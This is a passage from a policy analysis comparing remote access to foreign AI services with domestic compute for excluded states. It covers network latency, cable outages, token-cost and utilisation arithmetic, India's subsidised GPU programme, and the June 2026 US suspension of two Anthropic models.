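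Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km adds about 1 ms to a round trip, and a 10,000 km route adds about 100 ms. A model that generates 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, which is about 350 words of English. That delay therefore makes the answer only about 2% slower.

Real routes are slower than a straight cable because they bend around continents and network equipment adds delay. In June 2025 Microsoft measured a median round trip of 219 ms between its data centres in Johannesburg and Virginia, which are about 13,000 km apart. A straight cable would take about 130 ms. The measured delay adds just over 4% to the 5-second answer.

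Actual models are often slower too. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its users received 20 to 22 tokens a second on average. At that speed a 500-token answer takes about 24 seconds, and the distance from Johannesburg to Virginia adds less than 1% to the wait. Many current models also generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the network delay an even smaller share of the total. But some specialised chips generate more than 1,000 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same answer takes half a second and the distance adds 44%. As chips get faster, users far from the data centre will notice the distance more.

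*Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, citing a 2022 study in which the network often caused 20% to 40% of the total delay. It also gives typical figures of 100 to 200 ms per token and 50 to 150 ms per round trip. With those figures, the network would account for at most 0.3% of the time for a 500-token answer. A share of 20% to 40% is plausible for a one-word answer, such as when a bank's software checks whether a payment looks fraudulent.

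Queues can delay a response more than distance does. For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent very short requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in six regions. They collected more than 900,000 measurements in August 2025 and January 2026. A typical request got its first token soonest from a model in its own region. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of answers had begun was shortest when the model was on another continent.

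Network times stayed steady, so Martin and Dogar attribute the slow answers to queues, although they could not see inside Amazon's service. Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, and queues for current models may differ. Still, a country that replaced a large foreign service with a small domestic cluster could easily get slower answers at busy times.

### Uses that need a nearer computer

The result reverses when an answer must arrive within a fraction of a second or when a task needs many short exchanges one after another. The times in the table are rough engineering figures.

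| Use | Time available | Where the model should run |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, summarising, most coding | Several seconds or more | Anywhere |
| Live interpreting | 2 to 4 seconds | Anywhere with a steady connection |
| Spoken conversation | About 0.2 seconds for a natural pause | A data centre nearby |
| Agents that make many short calls | No fixed limit, but delays add up | Near the agent's data and tools |
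| Inspection on a production line | Tenths of a second | On site, or a data centre nearby |
| Steering a vehicle, balancing a robot, controlling a motor | About 1 to 100 ms | A chip in the device or machine |

People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. The network round trip from Johannesburg to Virginia takes at least that long, even before the model's processing time is added. Experts who spoke to Lehdonvirta and colleagues cited voice assistants as an example of a service that suffers when the server is too far away. A distant voice service still works, but the pauses are noticeable. Live interpreting tolerates more delay, since human interpreters also lag a few seconds behind the speaker.

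A car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres in 219 ms. Even a data centre in the next town would not be safe enough for steering or braking, because the car can lose its mobile signal. The same applies to a walking robot, which may correct its balance hundreds of times a second. A remote model can still plan the car's route or choose which shelf the robot visits next. In a factory, the controller that moves a machine's arm should be on the machine, while a model that detects faulty bottles can run on a server in the building.

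Uses such as cars and robots are a poor argument for domestic data centres, because they need a small chip in the device itself. American controls have concentrated on data-centre GPUs, and Chinese carmakers such as BYD have used Nvidia's in-car computers while those controls were in force. The models for cars and robots still have to be trained in a data centre, but it can be far away. A restriction that also covered chips for vehicles and machines would be much harder to defend as narrow, since no remote service could replace those chips.

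Distance slows an agent substantially when the model's answers are short. An agent that makes 200 calls in sequence, with a round trip of 100 ms for each, spends 20 seconds on the network, or 44 seconds from Johannesburg to Virginia. If the model generates 500 tokens per call at 100 tokens a second, generation takes almost 17 minutes, and the 100 ms round trips add about 2%, the same proportion as for a single call. If each answer has only 10 tokens, generation takes 20 seconds in total, and the same round trips double the time.

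Developers can often avoid this by running the agent's program in the same data centre as the model, so that only the first instruction and the final result cross the ocean. This works well for a software project that the developer can copy abroad, but not for an agent that consults patient records that must by law stay in South Africa, because each lookup still has to cross the ocean.

A similar problem affects one method of keeping text private. The customer's own computer runs the first and last layers of a model and a cloud computer runs the rest, so every step in writing the answer needs a round trip. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with a small model and a round trip of about 78 ms. Each step took 120 ms, of which the network accounted for 64% and the cloud GPU for 13%. From Johannesburg to Virginia, each step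 would take about a quarter of a second.

### A data centre in the next country

Where delay does matter, the data centre has to be close to users but doesn't have to be in the same country. Microsoft reports a round trip of 9 ms between its regions in northern Switzerland and west-central Germany, and 16 ms between eastern Norway and central Sweden. A Swiss company could run a voice service from Germany without its customers noticing the delay.

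Distances are longer in Africa, but services there can also reduce delay by using a closer foreign data centre. Ajao reports in *African Last-Mile Latency* that the hosting company Africloud measured delays of 62 ms from Johannesburg to Uganda and 70 ms from Lisbon to Nigeria. Africloud sells hosting in both cities, and these are its shortest measured paths to each country, so many users will have longer delays. Even so, a Ugandan voice service would have much less delay using Johannesburg than Virginia.

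Better networks can also reduce delay without any new AI chips. Starlink, the satellite internet service, used to route much of its African traffic through Frankfurt. After it opened gateways in Africa, delays had roughly halved in most of the continent's countries by May 2025, according to *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025). Zambia, Zimbabwe and Madagascar were among the countries that gained most. Nigeria gained little because most of its users already connected through Lagos.

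The nearest data centre may not offer the best model, however. When Martin and Dogar mapped Amazon's service, only three regions offered Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, while many more offered the smaller Haiku. A company may have to choose between a quick answer from a weaker model nearby and a slower one from a better model far away. An excluded state also needs a neighbour that can buy advanced chips and is willing to share them.

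### When cables break

Outages are a separate problem from delay. Undersea cables carry more than 90% of data traffic between continents, and they break about 100 times a year. Most breaks affect a single cable, and operators reroute the traffic. Breaks are serious when several cables fail together or a country has few alternatives.

On 14 March 2024 a suspected underwater rockslide off Côte d'Ivoire disabled four cables at once. The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) lists 13 affected countries, from The Gambia to South Africa. In *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries*, Tomé and Belson (2024) recorded disruptions of about 30 minutes in The Gambia and Guinea but more than 12 hours in Liberia. Côte d'Ivoire lost nearly all its internet service. African Business (2024) reported that banks in Nigeria and several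 other countries had to close because they could not process transactions.

Microsoft said the breaks had reduced the capacity serving its South African data centres and, together with earlier breaks in the Red Sea, had affected all its capacity in Africa. Teams and Office 365 also stopped working in some African countries that the breaks had not directly affected, until Microsoft rerouted its traffic later that day. The cables took much longer to repair. SAT-3 was working again by 6 April, while the operator of MainOne expected to finish repairs between 5 and 16 May, about two months after the break.

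Traffic inside most of the affected countries kept flowing because the exchange points where local networks connect to each other kept working. A model on a server in Accra would have stayed available to Ghanaian hospitals, as long as it did not rely on computers abroad to check passwords or licences. Continued access when international connections fail is a better argument for domestic compute than shorter delays are.

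The Red Sea cable breaks of September 2025 were milder. On 6 September a ship's anchor probably damaged four cables between Europe and Asia. According to Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, such accidents are common there because ships wait in the shallow waters to enter the Suez Canal. Techzine (2025) listed India, Pakistan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries affected.

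After the Red Sea cables were cut, most long-distance traffic took another route. Hicks, in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*, found that this traffic took 100 to 200 ms longer but lost almost no data. Connections through Jeddah, near the damage, did lose data. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud about delays but was no longer detecting problems by the end of the day, according to Barton (2025) in *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*. Kentik's measurements showed that the breaks had also slowed the other large clouds, though only Microsoft had announced a slowdown.

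Ponraj writes in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that users noticed slow video calls, unstable cloud applications and late payments. Someone waiting 5 seconds for a chatbot's written answer would hardly have noticed another 200 ms, but the same delay would have made a voice assistant awkward to use.

Similar failures continued in 2026. The SMW5 cable developed a fault about 11 km off Pakistan on 18 November and was back in service on 28 November (The Express Tribune, *PTA fixes submarine cable fault as internet connectivity returns to normal*, 2026). The same cable had failed in July. Pakistan has seven international cables, so it stayed online, but web traffic fell by up to 36% (Faisal, *Pakistan's Internet Back to Normal as PTA Restores Faulty SMW5 Undersea Cable*, 2026).

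Saint Lucia has fewer alternatives. In June a reported fibre cut took one of its largest internet providers offline for about 20 hours, and the country's traffic fell by about 60% (Ohlsen, 2026, *Natural disasters and government interference*). An office can usually tolerate losing its connection for 20 hours in a year, which is less than 0.25% of the time, but a hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients cannot.

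### Backup routes and backup machines

A second route often prevents the worst effects of a cable break. In March 2024, four cables that passed through the same place failed. Countries connected to Google's Equiano cable, which does not land in Côte d'Ivoire, stayed online more easily, and traffic on Equiano rose fourfold. Counting a country's cables can therefore overstate the reliability of its connection, because several may share a route.

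Text also needs very little capacity. A ministry of 50,000 officials, whose requests might peak at 625,000 tokens a second, would need about 20 megabits a second at four bytes per token, before network overhead. A few satellite terminals could carry that. Niger used satellites this way in March 2024, along with a land cable through Burkina Faso, and its disruption lasted just over two hours. Audio, images and video would need far more capacity. The satellite company may also be a foreign supplier that can end the service.

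Domestic data centres fail too. A power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 reduced internet traffic for at least five hours, and a local AI cluster would have needed its own generators to keep working. In March 2026 drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and at the end of April Amazon said its cloud region there still could not run customers' applications reliably. A local company that depended on that region alone would have been worse off than one that used a model in Virginia over a working cable.

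A hospital or grid operator needs two AI systems that are unlikely to fail at the same time, such as a foreign service and a small model on its own machines. The small model could handle the most urgent work while the connection to the foreign service was down.

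## What remote access costs compared with owning chips

A foreign AI service is usually cheaper than a country's own chips, mainly because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. Backup machines in a hospital or a power station, for example, sit idle on most days. The foreign service's price advantage shrinks if demand at home is large and steady enough to keep the chips busy. Exchange rates, taxes and shortages also affect the comparison.

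### What a token costs to produce

The cost of running a model on one's own server depends on three numbers:

*C* = *S* / (*M* × *u*)

- *C* is the cost per million tokens.
- *S* is the hourly cost of the server.
- *M* is how many million tokens it can produce in an hour at full load.
- *u* is the share of that capacity that people actually use.

For example, a server that costs $24 an hour and can produce 36 million tokens an hour makes them for about $0.67 per million if it is always busy. At 10% use, it produces only 3.6 million tokens an hour for nearly the same money, so the cost rises to about $6.70 per million.

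An owned server costs nearly as much per hour when idle as when busy, because most of the cost is for the chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a page of test results from a chip research firm, puts the full cost of owning an H100 in July 2026 at $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies, or $9.36 for a server with eight. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the price used in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), its electricity costs about $1.50 an hour, so cheaper power would reduce the total only modestly.

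Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how idle time affects the cost of running Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on two H100s that Azure rents out for $13.96 an hour. With one request a second and 256 tokens in each answer, the chips generated about 0.9 million tokens an hour, at $15.25 per million. With 25 requests a second, which was about the most they could handle, the cost fell to $0.87 per million. The $15.25 is slightly more than Anthropic charged for output from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model.

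Sharing lowers costs so much because a chip has to load the model's weights from memory for every step of writing, whether it is writing one answer or hundreds. SemiAnalysis replayed coding sessions on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model. A million tokens cost less than one cent with about 530 sessions running at once, and 18 cents with about one session running at roughly twice the speed. Most of these tokens were earlier text that the system had stored and could reuse with little computation, so neither figure can be compared with a normal price for output.

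A foreign provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many countries, because offices in New York are still open when those in Nairobi close. A single hospital or ministry cannot spread its demand this way. *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, the American insurer GEICO's account of its own experience, warns that running one's own model looks easiest to justify for low-traffic internal applications, but that estimates for these are also the most likely to be wrong.

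### A ministry's bill

The ministry of 50,000 officials described earlier, which uses 6 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens each working day, would need about 224 H100s to meet peak demand. It would use only about 8% of the chips' capacity over the year, because its officials work about 250 eight-hour days and average demand during those hours is a third of the peak.

API prices for modestly capable models are low. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) compares self-run models with APIs priced at $0.15 to $0.60 per million tokens. At DeepSeek's list prices in late 2025, a model of the size the ministry would run cost about $0.30 per million tokens for the ministry's mix of input and output. The table uses that price and the speeds DeepSeek published for its own servers.

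| Option | Cost per GPU-hour | Ministry's cost per year | Use of capacity needed to match the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| API at $0.30 per million tokens | None | $0.5 million | Not applicable |
| Own H100s, at a large cloud company's cost | $1.17 | $2.3 million | About 33% |
| H100s rented on demand from Azure | $6.98 | $13.7 million | Impossible at this price |

The ministry would pay more than four times as much to own its chips as to use the API, even if it could buy and run them as cheaply as the largest cloud companies do. It probably couldn't, and the table leaves out the cost of the engineers it would have to hire. DeepSeek's speeds are also hard to match. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, tests of a model of the same size on H100s gave costs of $0.59 to $2.18 per million tokens, with at most about 95 requests running at once.

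The answer changes if a government can pool demand, because hospitals work at night and non-urgent jobs, such as translating an archive, can run when offices are closed. DeepSeek, whose users were probably mostly in China and so in one time zone, reported in 2025 that it used 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak. It gave servers to its researchers when demand fell at night. A national service with a large cloud company's costs could match the $0.30 price by using a third of its chips' capacity. To match prices from $0.60 down to $0.15, it would need to use 17% to 67%.

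Hardware for running very small models can pay for itself much sooner. According to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a small business that buys one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, would recover the cost in about 290 days at 30 million tokens a day. At 1 million tokens a day, it would take 24 years. This calculation covers only hardware and electricity.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* gives a more discouraging figure. One continuously rented GPU would have to produce at least 3.7 billion tokens a month to compete with an API, and the one tested could produce only 288 million. But its output was only about 160 tokens a second while working, far below what a GPU can reach when it handles many requests together. The result therefore applies more to a lightly loaded machine than to a national service. *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026), from the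 consultancy IntuitionLabs, concludes that there is no universal break-even point, which seems right because so much depends on load.

All these comparisons apply only if an open-weight model is good enough for the work. If it is, an organisation that now pays about $15 per million output tokens for a strong closed model might save money by switching to an open one, even if the chips running it are idle much of the time.

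An excluded state may also have to keep using old chips, which cost more per token. When SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's newer GB200s, a million tokens cost $0.08 to $0.11, which makes the older H100s 7 to 20 times more expensive. A ban on new chips therefore makes foreign services more attractive, but only by raising the cost of domestic compute.

### Costs outside the price list

American providers generally set API prices in dollars, so the bill also depends on the exchange rate. The Nigerian naira lost about 70% of its value against the dollar between June 2023 and early 2024, so the same number of tokens then cost more than three times as much in naira. Many countries also tax imported digital services; India's rate is 18%. A company can usually reclaim the tax, but a hospital or school whose own services are exempt often cannot.

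Nvidia's chips are also priced in dollars and may be subject to import duty, so owning chips does not avoid these problems. But the owner pays most of the cost once, at a known exchange rate. An API customer, which usually earns local currency, bears the currency risk for as long as it uses the service.

The same price is also harder to afford in a poor country. A year of a $20-a-month subscription costs about 0.3% of GDP per person in the United States and about 9% in India. Providers sometimes adjust for this, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. But API prices are usually the same everywhere, so an Indian company that builds an AI tutor pays as much for tokens as a Californian company does, while selling to parents who can afford much less.

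The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, works best on the languages that were common in the text its designers used. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues found differences of up to 15 times between languages. The same year, Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of many languages paid more for API access and got worse results.

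The gap has since narrowed a good deal, at least for large languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a sample sentence under its old and new tokenisers:

| Language | Old tokeniser | New tokeniser | Tokens compared with English, old | Tokens compared with English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
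| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

OpenAI chose the sentence and the languages, and languages with little text online have probably gained less. A Telugu speaker would still pay almost twice as much as an English speaker for the same message and wait longer for the answer. A country that runs someone else's open-weight model on its own chips has the same problem, because the tokeniser comes with the model.

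Changing provider costs money too. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so the programming may take only a few days. Testing takes much longer, because a new model responds differently to the same instructions. A hospital, for example, has to check that its summaries are still safe. Suppose the hospital spends $40,000 a year on an API and a rival offers the same service for 30% less, a saving of $12,000 a year. If testing and staff time cost $50,000, the hospital needs more than four years to recover the money. Its current provider can therefore raise prices somewhat without losing the hospital, even in a competitive market.

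### Rationing

A low price is of little use if the provider has no capacity to sell. When chips are scarce, providers can charge more, but they often also ration their services. They can limit how many tokens a customer may use per minute, shrink subscription allowances, reserve capacity for customers with long contracts, or offer their newest models only to selected customers.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent GPUs in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out, because prices were high and almost nothing was available. Even the largest developers were short of compute. The investor Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, saying the company was giving up projects because it did not have enough. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic had limited its newest model to about forty organisations, for both capacity and security reasons.

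Indian companies were still struggling to get access to AI compute in October. According to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders and investors reported waiting three to four months for GPUs, long enough for an engineering team to lose a quarter. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, had been told to expect three to six months, and said the token allowances in AI subscriptions had fallen to a fifth of their peak.

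It is not clear that foreign customers fared worse than American ones. The Indian companies waited a long time, but American companies also had to queue. Anthropic's choice of forty organisations is hard to interpret because it was made partly for security reasons. A fair test would compare how long customers of the same size in different countries waited and how often providers refused their requests, but providers do not seem to publish such data.

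Customers in excluded states will probably still do badly in a shortage. Providers are likely to favour customers who spend a lot, sign long contracts and bring little legal risk. A health ministry in a country under export controls might meet none of these criteria, and so lose out even if nobody decided to discriminate against it.

Customers can protect themselves by reserving capacity, but this removes much of the financial advantage of remote access. Rahul Agarwalla, an investor, told Business Standard that three-year commitments were a better way to get capacity but that start-ups found it hard to forecast their demand. A company that reserves chips for three years pays for them whether or not it uses them, as an owner does, but has no chips at the end.

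### Whether to import AI or build capacity

Economists would normally advise a country to import what others make more cheaply, and there is a good case for doing so with AI. Snow, in *The myth of AI independence*, argues that the large American cloud companies can supply capacity faster and more cheaply than governments that build from scratch, partly because they have more bargaining power with Nvidia. National projects also remain dependent on Nvidia, which has roughly 90% of the market for AI chips. A government that imports AI services can spend the savings on training teachers, connecting clinics or collecting data in local languages.

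Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that public money should go to data in India's many languages rather than to computing, because computing gets cheaper every year without Indian public spending and a chip is outdated within a few years. The argument is sound over a decade but did not hold in early 2026, when GPU rents were high. Better algorithms can make a given level of AI ability cheaper even while the rent on each chip rises.

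People who favour building domestic compute think a price comparison leaves out most of what a country gains from it. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), a report on a conference at Duke University, argues that countries that rely on others' infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. Researchers without affordable compute also cannot build, test or audit AI systems. Even open-weight models can remain out of reach for people who lack the computers and expertise to run them, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study.

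Bargaining power is probably the strongest argument for owning chips. If a country can run an open-weight model at home for $1.30 per million tokens, a foreign provider cannot charge it much more than that for equally good service. This limit on price holds even if the country buys almost everything abroad, as long as it could expand its own service fairly quickly. A modest cluster and a trained team might therefore be worth running at a loss. But the limit does not apply to the best closed models, and a cap on chips weakens it because the provider knows the country cannot expand.

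The argument about skills is plausible but harder to assess. Engineers who run a cluster learn skills that API customers do not, such as scheduling work and repairing failures, but they can learn much of this on rented machines. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), which supports national investment in compute, stresses that chips are of little use without reliable electricity and people who can operate them. A country with frequent power cuts might do better to fix its grid first.

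Tax revenue is a weaker reason to own chips. A data centre pays property and business taxes and buys electricity, but it employs few people once it is running, and governments often offer tax breaks to attract one. Much of the spending on a data centre goes on imported chips. A country also collects these taxes when a foreign company owns the data centre, so they are more a reason to host chips than to own them.

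Small countries could share the cost. Speakers at the Duke conference proposed that several countries pool their compute, which would keep the machines busier and give each member a say in running them. The members would have to agree on who pays, who goes first when demand exceeds supply, and how to stop the largest contributor from dominating. They would also need a lawful way to send protected data to each other.

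### India's subsidised chips

India has tried a mix of the two approaches. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with more than 40% of the money for compute. Private data-centre companies bid to supply GPU time, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price. The government pays part of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, but mostly does not buy chips itself.

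India's subsidised GPU prices are very low. The government's press bureau, PIB, advertises more than 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees (about $0.70) an hour. A reply in parliament's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2025) gives an average winning bid of 115 rupees and a 40% subsidy, which would leave the user paying 69 rupees. The best chips cost more. veda.ng, a personal site that follows the programme's official records, lists the winning bid for an H100 at 153 rupees an hour. After a 40% subsidy, the user would pay about $1, around a seventh of Azure's on-demand price.

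Use has been disappointing. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers. According to the letter, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 38% of them to users, and users were running only 22%. The government has not published these numbers, but a senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) also said there was not enough uptake. The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time in advance.

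Low use cancels out much of the low price. A typical recent bid for an H100 is 140 rupees an hour. At 22% use, each hour of useful work costs about 640 rupees ($7), roughly what Azure charges for an hour on demand. Until now, suppliers have borne most of the cost of idle time, unless they found other customers for the chips.

By August 2026 India's government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The programme's 38,000 GPUs could deliver that in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest users, because one start-up, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The programme has therefore helped produce Indian models, though many of its chips have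 stood idle.

The idle chips are puzzling, because Indian founders were complaining of a shortage in the same month that the official complained of low demand. The chips may be idle partly because the programme offers them on terms that many companies cannot use. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who says that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to fine-tune a model. According to the same consultant, more than 60% of the start-ups that apply want GPUs for inference. A company that serves customers every day cannot depend on a seven-day lease. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that past breakdowns at a public supercomputer were a concern, and that much of the hardware suited inference better than frontier training.

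*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila Institution, suggests giving users vouchers to spend on private clouds that meet open standards. Users could then get access to chips immediately and leave a supplier whose service was poor. Vouchers would probably increase compute use, but some of the subsidy would go to the cloud companies that already have the best service, which may be foreign.

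Better lease terms might bring many of India's idle chips into use, so its experience is not a good argument against domestic compute in general. It does suggest that low prices alone are not enough. India could also tolerate some idle chips because it was free to buy more GPUs when demand grew. A country under a cap would waste part of a fixed allowance whenever a chip sat idle, so it would have to run its programme much better than India has so far.

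## How a service can be cut off, and what that costs

A foreign supplier can switch off a remote service in minutes but normally cannot switch off domestic chips, although those are expensive when they sit idle. In June 2026, every foreign user of Anthropic's two newest models, including those in allied countries, lost access in one evening because of a US government order.

### Who can stop a request

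When a hospital asks a model abroad for a summary, the provider's computers check the hospital's API key, the country the request seems to come from and the name of the model. The provider can make any of these checks fail by closing the hospital's account, blocking the country or withdrawing the model from all users. The hospital then receives an error message instead of the summary.

The provider's home government has the strongest powers to force a provider to cut off service, through export controls or sanctions. Sanctions usually forbid nearly all dealings with a named person, company or country, so they cover email as well as AI. Other governments can also force a cutoff if the provider does business in their territory. So can the customer's own government, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.

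Providers also end services under their own terms. They list the countries they serve, forbid certain uses and reserve the right to suspend accounts. They routinely retire old models, usually with a few months' notice, and customers must then test a replacement on the provider's schedule.

Companies between the provider and the customer can also interrupt the service. Many customers buy Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and lose access if the cloud company closes their account. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards from Russian banks stopped working with foreign sellers, including those still willing to serve Russians. Some interruptions are accidents, like the cable failures described earlier. Few ChatGPT users had any contract with Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, but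 a fault there disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) recounts.

### Chips already delivered

A delivered chip works until it wears out, as long as its owner has power, spare parts and suitable software. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. That is roughly eight faults a year for every 100 chips, though a restart fixes many of them and training strains chips more than office use does. If 5% of a country's chips failed for good each year and it could not replace any, 77% would still work after five years.

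Chips also become outdated because new models often use compact number formats that older chips don't support. For example, the A100 of 2020 cannot calculate directly in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The owner can usually convert the model, but it then needs more memory or runs more slowly. Owners also depend on the manufacturer for drivers and security fixes, which its government can forbid it to provide. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from some of those factories.

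A chip cutoff therefore takes effect much more slowly than an API cutoff. A state that can no longer buy chips still has nearly all its compute a month later and has some years to find other suppliers, while a state that loses an API may have no time to prepare.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

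At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that customers do not give their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

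The government was worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the reported weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly every new release. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

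David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a different account, saying officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the facts murky. The two sides were already in conflict because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, some observers saw the order as further punishment. Foreign customers, such as banks in Toronto or Lyon, lost the service even though they had no part in that conflict.

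The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective at once. Rozenshtein explains that the department can send such a letter without the public notice and comments that come before an ordinary regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

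The Commerce Department based the letter on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter's licence requirement applied to foreigners everywhere. The department also treated using a model through an API as an export, although BIS had long held that using software remotely was not one.

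A Harvard Law Review essay doubts that using a model "releases" its technology in the legal sense, since users never receive the weights. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But legal doubts did not protect foreign customers in practice, because Anthropic complied the same evening. A supplier that risks heavy penalties will normally comply with an order before contesting it.

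Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its international partners at that point, so foreign organisations waited longest for the model most useful in cyber defence.

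Lutnick attached conditions, and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could impose the controls again if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

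### Reactions at the G7

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). Fortune (2026) reported his warning that a single government could "turn off the switch". Macron promised more money for French AI as insurance.

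India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest. He said that all democratic countries should have access to such models so that they could protect their critical systems, according to his website (PM India, 2026). In the English text of the speech published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, he also argued that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier challenged critics to find a more trusted partner than Europe, Bertuzzi reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

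Macron and Modi asked for access for democracies, and Macron said that democracies wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes. A plan to admit "trusted partners" would address their complaint but still leave many excluded states without access.

### What the case is evidence for

Critics of the narrowness argument can cite this case. Customers lost access to the newest models within hours, on a Friday evening, without warning. Canada, France and Japan had done nothing to provoke the cutoff. If close allies can lose access like this, an excluded state can hardly rely on keeping it.

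Supporters of relying on foreign access can answer that ordinary work went on. A company using Fable to draft contracts could switch to Opus 4.8 that night. Fable was already passing many questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8 as a safeguard, so users lost little on those questions. The models were only three days old, and most large companies had not yet built them into their products. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that the controls were lifted 18 days after the suspension, much less time than a country would need to build a data centre.

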